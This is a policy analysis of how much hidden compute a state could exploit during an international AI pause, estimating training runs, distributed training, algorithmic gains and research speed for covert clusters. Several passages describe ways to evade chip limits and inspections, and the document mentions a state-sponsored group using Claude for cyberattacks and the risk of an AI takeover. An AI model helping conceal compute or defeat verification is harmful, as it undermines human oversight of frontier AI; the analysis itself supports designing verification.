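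The draft also limits hardware. No unmonitored facility could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and states would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few hobbyists own that many. Under the table's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the training ceiling in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

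Scher and colleagues calculate two years instead of five because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, the same chips would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

The chips' memory would also limit the size of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers). Without slower workarounds, they could train a model of up to about 80 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

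One commenter on the proposal objected that the chip limit is too strict. At 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match Grok 4's training run, and neither that run nor any other has caused a catastrophe. The commenter suggested allowing 64 H100s, which would take about 50 years to match it even if methods became ten times as efficient. The reply was that the chip limit exists to enforce the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, not to keep people below Grok 4's total. Assuming only a tenfold improvement in 50 years is also risky, since developers would reach that in just over two years if efficiency tripled each year.

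The reply justifies a strict limit for an agreement that might last decades, but the objection is stronger for a short pause. Under the table's assumptions, 64 H100s would perform 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is below the ceiling, but under Scher and colleagues' assumptions they would reach the ceiling in six months. A higher limit would also be easier to enforce, since MIRI itself says that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

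### Better methods make the same chips go further

Analysts describe the effect of rising algorithmic efficiency with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If researchers find a way to reach the same capability with a third of the FLOP, the efficiency gain is 3, and 10,000 chips can do the work that previously took 30,000. Published estimates of the annual gain differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

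*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. It counted only gains in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Epoch AI's analysis of how long training runs should last used the same central figure, with an interval of two to six times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median of these lines implies a gain of 16 times a year, and a weighted average implies about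 60. MIRI expected a gain of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

Critics of the MIRI estimate point out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Many newer models also use more compute on each answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is spent when people use them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author has produced some of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of 10-fold progress a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

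The table below shows how many H100s a state would need to match Grok 4's total in 90 days at each rate. Without any gain, it would need about 161,000. The calculation assumes the state can use all the new methods as soon as they exist.

| Gain per year | Gain in three months | H100s needed then | Gain in three years | H100s needed then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 122,000 | 27 times | 6,000 |
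| 6 times | 1.6 times | 103,000 | 216 times | 740 |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 90,000 | 1,000 times | 160 |
| 16 times | 2 times | 80,000 | 4,096 times | 40 |
| 60 times | 2.8 times | 58,000 | 216,000 times | Less than 1 |

The choice of estimate hardly matters over three months, because even the highest one multiplies a cluster's effective size by less than three. It greatly changes how much training a cluster can do over three years. The bottom row gives reason to doubt that such a high rate could last, since it implies that a single H100 would match Grok 4's training run. But even at a rate of three times a year, a cluster of 6,000 chips becomes a serious concern in a long agreement.

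A hidden programme might not achieve any of these rates, because the whole field produced them while working in the open with fast-growing amounts of compute. Epoch AI thinks that better training data explains much of the gain. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with only 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. A hidden team could distil existing models, but distillation is better for catching up with a stronger model than for overtaking it.

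Some improvements also help mainly in large runs. The Epoch AI review describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that is far beyond the range of the experiments.

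If this pattern holds, a small cluster benefits less than the averages suggest from new methods, and it may also be poorly suited to developing them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature review and small-scale tests by a University of Chicago team, which concluded that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

### How long a run should last

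A long run has a hidden cost if methods are improving quickly, because the developer commits to a method at the start. Suppose a programme has to finish by a fixed date. If its run takes *L* years, it can use only methods that exist *L* years before that date. With efficiency growing at a continuous rate *g* per year, the effective compute at the end is proportional to:

L × exp(−gL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI combines a threefold annual gain from methods with a 1.35-fold gain from cheaper hardware, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is then 8.6 months, the figure Epoch AI gives, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

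A hidden cluster that receives no new chips gains nothing from cheaper hardware, so if training methods improve threefold a year, its best run lasts about 11 months. If they improve 16-fold a year, the best run lasts a little over four months, because the team would do better to wait for improved methods before starting. If a pause stopped progress in methods, the team would have no reason to wait. The one-year column of the first table is close to the most that a programme can get out of its chips in a year, unless methods improve much faster than threefold a year.

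### Training spread over several sites

The calculations so far treat each cluster as a single machine. If a state splits its chips among several sites, the chips have to exchange data over long distances.

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the parameters that would improve its results. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update before any takes the next step. They repeat this many thousands of times. If they skipped the exchange, they would produce several separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

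For example, a list of adjustments for 12 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. A link of 5 gigabits per second, which is fast for a household, would take about 38 seconds to send it. If the chips took 5 seconds to calculate each step, they would spend almost 90 per cent of the time waiting. Links inside a data centre are much faster, so the wait is short.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", makes the exchange less frequent. Each of *M* sites trains its own copy for a set number of steps, *H*, and only then reports how far its parameters have moved:

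average change = (1/M) × sum over sites of (old parameters − new parameters)

The system treats this average as one large gradient, uses it to update the shared model and sends the updated model back to the sites. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. In the example above, if the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, they would calculate for 500 seconds and wait for 38, so the chips would be busy 93 per cent of the time.

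A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in parts, lets the chips continue training while the data travels, and rounds the transmitted numbers to 4 bits. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 398* that it needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth for a similar result. But its developers had trained only models of up to 4 billion parameters with it, and relied on simulations for larger ones. The company Prime Intellect used an open version of the original DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters.

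Both versions of DiLoCo still make every site wait for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind team removed that requirement. A central program combines the updates from whichever sites have reported, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets late sites catch up. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent breakdowns, the cluster spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work when the chips formed a single group and 86 per cent when they formed 16 groups. The team's real experiments used thousands of chips.

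*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard benchmarks. If a site failed, the run lost only that site's latest contribution, so inspectors who closed one site of a hidden programme would slow its training run without ending it.

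These results show that a state can train a model of moderate size at several distant sites with little loss of quality, but not that it can train a frontier model that way. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest run on scattered hardware at about 0.1 per cent of a frontier run, which would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP if the frontier run were Grok 4. A single cluster of 1,000 H100s could do as much in about two weeks. Google did train its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, but it connects them with its own very fast network.

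Nobody has measured how much efficiency a frontier-scale run would lose over slower links. If it lost 20 per cent, for example, a state with 10,000 H100s spread across ten sites would get the work of 8,000 at one site. A state could tolerate that loss for the sake of secrecy, and the loss is smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips are missing. It would probably grow with the number of sites, because each copy of the model would train on less of the data between exchanges.

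Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across a few clusters from training on hardware that many volunteers contribute, and say that people often confuse the two in policy debates. A state's hidden programme would almost certainly train across a few clusters. Kryś and colleagues expect both kinds of training to be harder to detect and shut down, and they warn that developers could split up a run to stay below a legal limit.

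The draft agreement was vulnerable to runs split in this way. It already banned linking small groups of chips for forbidden training, but inspectors who found one group might not have been able to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a resulting change to the draft. The limit on unmonitored chips now covers memory as well as speed, with a maximum of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s.

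MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, all visited by technicians, so MIRI thinks it is very unlikely to stay secret. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and MIRI announced it before publishing the full study. The estimate is reassuring about networks of tiny sites, but it doesn't cover a state that has hidden five or ten clusters of several thousand chips each and is willing to break the chip limit.

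### Which clusters could produce a new frontier model within a year

A pause stops the declared frontier from advancing, so a hidden programme has a fixed target. Under the first table's assumptions and with no improvement in methods, the programme would need about 40,000 H100s running for a full year to match Grok 4's training compute, and about 103,000 to match the guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model. Both figures leave out experiments, breakdowns and the losses from using several sites.

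Clusters of 16 and 1,000 H100s are therefore both far too small. In a year, 1,000 H100s could do about four times as much training as DeepSeek did for V3, but that is only 1 per cent of the 2026 guess. Better methods could not plausibly make up a hundredfold difference within a year, because the team would have to wait for them and then still have time to train.

Algorithmic efficiency matters a little more for 10,000 H100s. In a year they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a large model but not an exceptional one, since Epoch AI has projected that about 30 models will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If the team chose the best time to start, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would add almost nothing to its effective compute. A 16-fold gain would roughly double it, to about half of Grok 4's total. Even a 60-fold gain would multiply it by only 5.4, to about 7 ×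 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Grok 4's total but still short of the 2026 guess. Full use of 8-bit arithmetic could double these totals, so a cluster this size could reach the 2026 guess only if almost everything went in its favour.

If inspectors found 98.5 per cent of two million H100s, they would miss 30,000. Those chips would produce about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, or three quarters of Grok 4's total, and a competent team with efficient 8-bit training could exceed that. The hidden cluster would probably still fall short of the best models of 2026, but it would come close enough that another government could not safely ignore it.

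A state with 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's total training compute in under five months and approach the 2026 guess in a year. It could plausibly train a new frontier model if it also had the researchers and the data. Such a cluster would be hard to hide at a single site, and training across several sites would depend on methods that nobody has publicly demonstrated at this scale over ordinary network links. Smaller clusters could still run or improve existing models, which can take far less compute than training a new one.

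## What hidden chips can do without a large training run

A hidden cluster can do more than the size of its largest possible training run suggests. Even frontier developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

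Suppose a state has 10,000 hidden H100s and a copy of a model that took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about ten years to train such a model from scratch, but they could start running the copy the same day. The state could also train the copy further, run small experiments, or use the model for research, cyber or military work.

### Further training of an existing model

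Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems step by step. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Post-training can take little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek later reported that turning the base version of its V3 model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used for V3. R1 solved 80 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 39 per cent for V3. Ten thousand H100s could do that much post-training in about 15 hours, though DeepSeek's chip-hour figure probably leaves out failed attempts.

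The compute needed for post-training has probably risen since then. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that post-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training, but that this may not last as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. If post-training a 2026 frontier model took a tenth of the compute in the example above, 10,000 H100s would need about a year. A state could still use those chips to adapt an existing model to one kind of task, such as finding flaws in software, much sooner than it could improve the model's general abilities.

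### Small experiments that find better methods

Researchers have discovered many improvements in AI methods with very few chips. Barnett added up the compute used in the original papers' experiments for 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine used negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed no full training run to confirm. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the same amount of computation in ten seconds.

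Barnett's totals understate how much compute research takes. They leave out failed experiments, later work confirming that methods work in large models, and closed developers' unpublished work. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute, and a team short of chips would stop unpromising experiments sooner.

The compute needed to develop new methods is also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used for each grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with 10,000 H100s, for example, could run about 125 projects of that size in a year. If one in ten succeeded, it would have about a dozen new methods.

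Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while the University of Chicago team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute. Both can be right if most improvements are small and need little compute, and a few large ones account for much of the total gain. A hidden cluster could then find plenty of the small ones, though it might have trouble confirming that they work at frontier scale. Inspectors would find this work particularly hard to stop, because a useful experiment can fit on fewer than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

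### Running copies of a model as researchers

A state could also use its chips to run an existing model as a workforce of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A "copy" here means one agent at work. A group of chips can hold a single set of weights (the model's internal numbers) and serve many agents at once, so the number of copies depends mainly on how fast the chips produce text:

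copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

Figures DeepSeek published in 2025 about its own service imply that each chip produces roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents could run 200,000 copies of a model like DeepSeek's V3, with each copy producing 50 tokens per second. A frontier model probably needs more computing per token. If it needs ten times as much, the number of copies falls to 20,000. These illustrative estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. Agents that read long documents need more computing and memory, while newer methods make models more efficient.

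Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents on its main internal research platform. A hidden cluster could therefore run a workforce of similar size on a tiny fraction of a leading developer's chips. But the two workforces would be less alike than their sizes suggest, because agents may spend much of their time waiting for results, and Anthropic's agents have far more compute for experiments. If the hidden project gave half its chips to experiments, it could run 10,000 copies, each with half a chip for experiments. If a frontier developer set aside 500,000 chips for experiments, each of 30,000 agents would have about 17.

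Running many copies of an AI model does not make up for its poor judgement either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models that treat researchers as interchangeable and add them up. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to 20,000 copies of an AI model that cannot tell a good research question from a bad one.

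The project might not need its own chips for this work. Lifland warns that models on public services could do AI research, and that the results could then reach a developer that is supposed to be holding back. Inspectors who looked only for hidden chips would miss this research.

### Cyber and military work

Running a model for cyber work takes modest compute. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 genuine ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. If all of that money had been spent renting H100s at $2 an hour, each task would have taken 76 chip-hours, and 10,000 H100s could have done about 130 tasks an hour.

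In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary service rather than their own chips, so the company could notice them and close their accounts. With hidden chips, the same group could have worked without anyone else seeing the logs or cutting off its access.

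Much less is public about military use. Armed forces can use models to sort intercepted messages, examine satellite images or compare plans, and some of this work can run on a single server. An agreement limited to frontier development would probably leave most of it legal. MIRI's draft does so by allowing existing models to stay in use. A state would then have little reason to hide chips for this work unless it had a forbidden model to run on them.

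A pause would, however, keep an old model useful for longer. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities have been doubling every five months. At that pace, a copied model soon falls behind the tools that defenders can buy, but if a pause stops new models, the copy stays close to the best available.

### Research elasticity

To compare a hidden project's research with a frontier developer's, analysts need to know how much compute affects the speed of progress. A simple assumption is:

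speed of progress ∝ (research compute)ᵃ

The exponent *a* is the research elasticity. If *a* is 1, a project with half the compute moves at half the speed. If *a* is 0, compute makes no difference. A project with 1 per cent of the frontier's compute moves at 10 per cent of the frontier's normal speed if *a* is 0.5 (0.01^0.5) and at 25 per cent if *a* is 0.3, so a low research elasticity helps a state that hides chips.

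| Share of the frontier's research compute | Speed if *a* = 0.3 | Speed if *a* = 0.5 | Speed if *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 32% | 20% |

The top row is the closest to a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and that each of the largest two or three companies would have 15 to 20 per cent of them. Its growth rate of 2.25 times a year implies about 44 million in December 2026, or 7 to 9 million for each of those companies. The hidden cluster would have a little over 0.1 per cent as much compute as one of them. If the company spent half its compute on research and the hidden project spent all of its own, the project would have about 0.25 per cent of the company's research compute, and the speed would be 5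 per cent if *a* is 0.5 or 17 per cent if *a* is 0.3.

Researchers have not agreed on a measurement of *a*, but Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate part of it from budgets. A developer that spends its money well will buy chips until another dollar of chips adds no more to its research than another dollar of staff. In that case, raising an input by 1 per cent raises research effort by 1 per cent times that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the rest, 1 per cent more compute would add about 0.67 per cent to research effort.

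Doubling the effort may less than double progress, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Economists express this with another exponent, λ, which is at most 1. In this example *a* would be 0.67 × λ, or 0.33 if λ were 0.5 and 0.67 if λ were 1. That range includes 0.5 and comes close to 0.3. But the budget method applies to small changes around a developer's present mix of chips and staff, so it may not hold for a hidden project with hundreds of times less compute.

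### Are experiments or ideas the bottleneck?

For a change that large, the important question is whether good researchers can make up for missing chips. Some people argue that they can, because careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Others argue that every idea eventually needs a test, and that testing frontier methods requires frontier-sized clusters.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly they did. If σ is above 1, chips and researchers replace each other fairly easily,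 and if it is 0, they don't replace each other at all.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. σ was 2.58 when they measured research compute in raw FLOP and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frontier models had grown so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper.

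The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the OpenAI estimate at the start of this section, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute.

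The dispute over σ matters a great deal for a hidden cluster. The illustration below uses the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with both disputed values of σ and the middle case of 1. It assumes that the hidden project has 1 per cent of a frontier developer's research compute, and that compute accounts for two thirds of the frontier developer's research budget. The percentages show the hidden project's research effort relative to the frontier developer's.

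| How easily researchers replace compute | With as many researchers as the frontier | With a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 20% | 3% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 5% | 2% |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1% | 1% |

If λ is 0.5, the speed of progress is the square root of effort, so these projects would move at 10 to 45 per cent of the frontier's speed. If λ is 1, speed equals effort. The higher figures require a staff as large as a frontier developer's, which a secret project would struggle to recruit. With a tenth of the staff, a project would not gain much even if compute could easily substitute for researchers. AI systems could make up for the missing staff only if they were as good at research.

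Two other groups make opposing assumptions about how far research can go without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which algorithmic progress follows spending on compute. They find that growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete must be proportional to growth in compute, which would hold back a project with a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the opposite possibility, in which AI systems become much more capable on existing hardware by finding software improvements. Neither paper gives a measured value of *a*. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes runaway progress from software alone, so their result isn't evidence against it.

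### What is known about automated AI research

A hidden cluster would be much more dangerous if the AI systems doing research on it could keep improving themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings, so the trend needs an independent check.

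In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The study is small, but it suggests that a hidden project could get by with fewer engineers while still needing experienced researchers to choose the questions and judge the answers.

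Surveys and company reports are more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, and of about four times among Anthropic staff who used its Mythos Preview model. They also quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though OpenAI did not say how large that share was.

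Cunningham and colleagues ask whether these gains are enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without additional people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better methods on AI capability > 1

They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better methods on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The feedback loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, although it appears to be strengthening.

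The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year. At that rate, with the other inputs unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He distinguishes between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it produces from a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate with a fixed number of people and chips, because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks people still have to do, and capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty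 about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

Below the threshold, a hidden project with a fixed number of people and chips would slow down as ideas became harder to find. Above it, a small project could accelerate too, because Tadepalli's conditions do not depend on how many chips or people it has. But in his equations, a project with 1 per cent of the frontier's staff and compute takes 100 to the power λ times as long to reach the same point, which is 10 times as long if λ is 0.5 and 100 times as long if λ is 1.

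Even this estimate may overstate what a small cluster could do. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training slows progress. A small cluster would run short of those chips sooner than a large one, so the 49 per cent figure should not be applied to it.

Acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as reducing the compute a model needs to run, and some of these improvements have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimization can at most double its speed. But even one doubling would let a hidden cluster run twice as many copies of a model.

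### Published and stolen weights

Running or improving a model requires its weights, which are the result of all the computing that went into training it. Anyone can download published weights such as DeepSeek-V3's, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fit easily in the memory of 16 H100s. A government may also be able to get the unpublished weights of its own country's companies without stealing them. Both kinds would still be available during a pause. A hidden project that obtained the weights of a rival's best model would start with a better model than it could train on its own chips.

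*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, by the team behind Plan A, says that a leak of weights would "greatly accelerate covert projects". Under Plan A, governments would therefore keep weights inside secure data centres, and each research data centre could send out only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a file the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days to leave, so the limit alone would not prevent a theft. But a public database would keep a copy of everything sent out, giving outsiders a chance to notice the theft.

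Stolen weights improve a hidden project's starting position more than its speed. The project catches up with the model it copied, then has to improve on it with its own chips and people. Better AI researchers might speed it up too, but how much depends on the same uncertain feedback loop.

### Algorithms that spread to hidden projects

Methods are much harder to contain than weights, because a researcher can remember an important idea and take it home. Under Plan A, companies would publish their algorithms, code and documentation almost immediately. Critics object that this would give hidden projects the results of the whole world's research. Some fear that somebody will publish a learning method so efficient that even a small cluster could produce dangerous AI, and they would prefer legal limits on what researchers may tell one another.

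Plan A's team accepts that algorithms will probably leak to hidden projects. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would escape under different rules, and asks security experts to improve on them. The multipliers below are illustrative and assume that efficiency triples each year at the frontier and that a hidden project receives the stated share of each year's proportional (logarithmic) gain.

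| Rules | Share that leaks | Gain after one year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | 67% | 2.1 times | 9 times |
| Research inside a secure area, with edited reports | 47% | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| Researchers and auditors confined to the site | 14% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

The team still chose public research, partly because it thinks that protecting algorithms from a determined state is extremely difficult, and that if researchers and auditors come and go, they will almost certainly report most of what they learn to their governments. This is a strong reply for the American and Chinese governments, since they are also the most capable of running a large hidden project. It is weaker for other states, which would have no inspectors present.

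The team also worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. If everyone can read the research, outside experts can help check for violations and find mistakes in a company's safety case, which is its argument that a model is safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods, since they could not keep them to themselves.

Plan A's main safeguard is to limit the discovery of new methods. In a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, the team points out that new algorithms spread to hidden projects but compute doesn't, so in the scenario the declared frontier advances mainly by using more compute. This would help only as long as the participants held back algorithmic progress. Plan A's openness would not stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use, a problem that a commenter raised on the same post.

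Fist and colleagues think openness about the general science of AI would have little effect on the balance between American and Chinese companies, because the leading ones probably know most of it already. They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Their proposal is also much narrower than Plan A's, since it covers things like trends and technical metrics but not the full code behind a frontier model.

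The new methods available to a hidden project during a short pause depend on what the parties have agreed to stop. If they stop all frontier research, the project can use only what was known when the pause began and what it discovers itself. If they stop only large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods that nobody is yet allowed to use at full scale. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang" and warns that other actors could steal it. With efficiency tripling each year, six months of such research would raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.7, and a hidden project that obtained all of it could do as much with 10,000 chips as it could previously do with 17,000.

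## Whether a hidden cluster matters during a short pause

There is a simple argument that hidden chips would hardly matter during a pause of up to about a year:

1. The hidden chips are a small fraction of those that frontier developers use in the open.
2. A state can't add many more within a few months.
3. AI progress takes both compute and time.
4. A state that cheats will therefore have gained little by the time the pause ends.

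Plan A expects covert projects to be slow because compute drives progress and a covert project would have far less of it than an open one. It has a ten-year agreement in mind, so the point is even stronger for a six-month pause. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives a reason to stop before inspectors are ready, calling a slowdown "a precondition and immediate goal" because it would buy time to build checks against covert development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to "buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then negotiating a longer slowdown.

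Dean and Larsen propose something milder, a 15 per cent cap on the compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI rapidly speeds up progress. They say that year "should be used to implement a more durable policy regime".

Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and Dean and Larsen expect that a one-year delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. They want a short delay as the start of something longer, so the argument also has to hold if the pause is extended.

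David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects agreements with China altogether. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). The short-pause argument is a partial answer to him. If cheating gains a state very little in six months, a pause can start before anyone can verify it properly.

Large numbers of chips can sometimes be installed quickly. In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, according to the company. But it worked in the open, had chips on order, and could negotiate with a local power company. A state that matched this speed in secret, starting on the first day of a six-month pause, would have about two months left to use the chips. It would also be buying and building just when other governments had begun to look for such activity. Chips that were ready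 before the pause are a more serious problem.

### The gain in months of progress

Research elasticity, the exponent that links research speed to compute, turns a hidden stock into a gain in time:

months gained = months of pause × (hidden research compute ÷ frontier research compute)ᵃ

A month gained is the progress a leading developer would have made in one month at its pre-pause speed. The table assumes that the hidden project starts at the frontier, stays undiscovered and progresses at a constant speed.

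| Share of a frontier developer's research compute | Elasticity | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 11 | 38 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 18 | 60 |

If a leading developer has about 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and uses half of them for research, 1 per cent of its research compute is 40,000 H100-equivalents and 10 per cent is 400,000. The 30,000 chips missed by a search that finds 98.5 per cent would equal 0.75 per cent. The first two rows are therefore a reasonable guide to what a fairly successful inventory would miss. In the last two, the inventory has gone badly wrong and the state can run 400,000 chips, which would draw about 520 MW if they were H100s, without anyone noticing.

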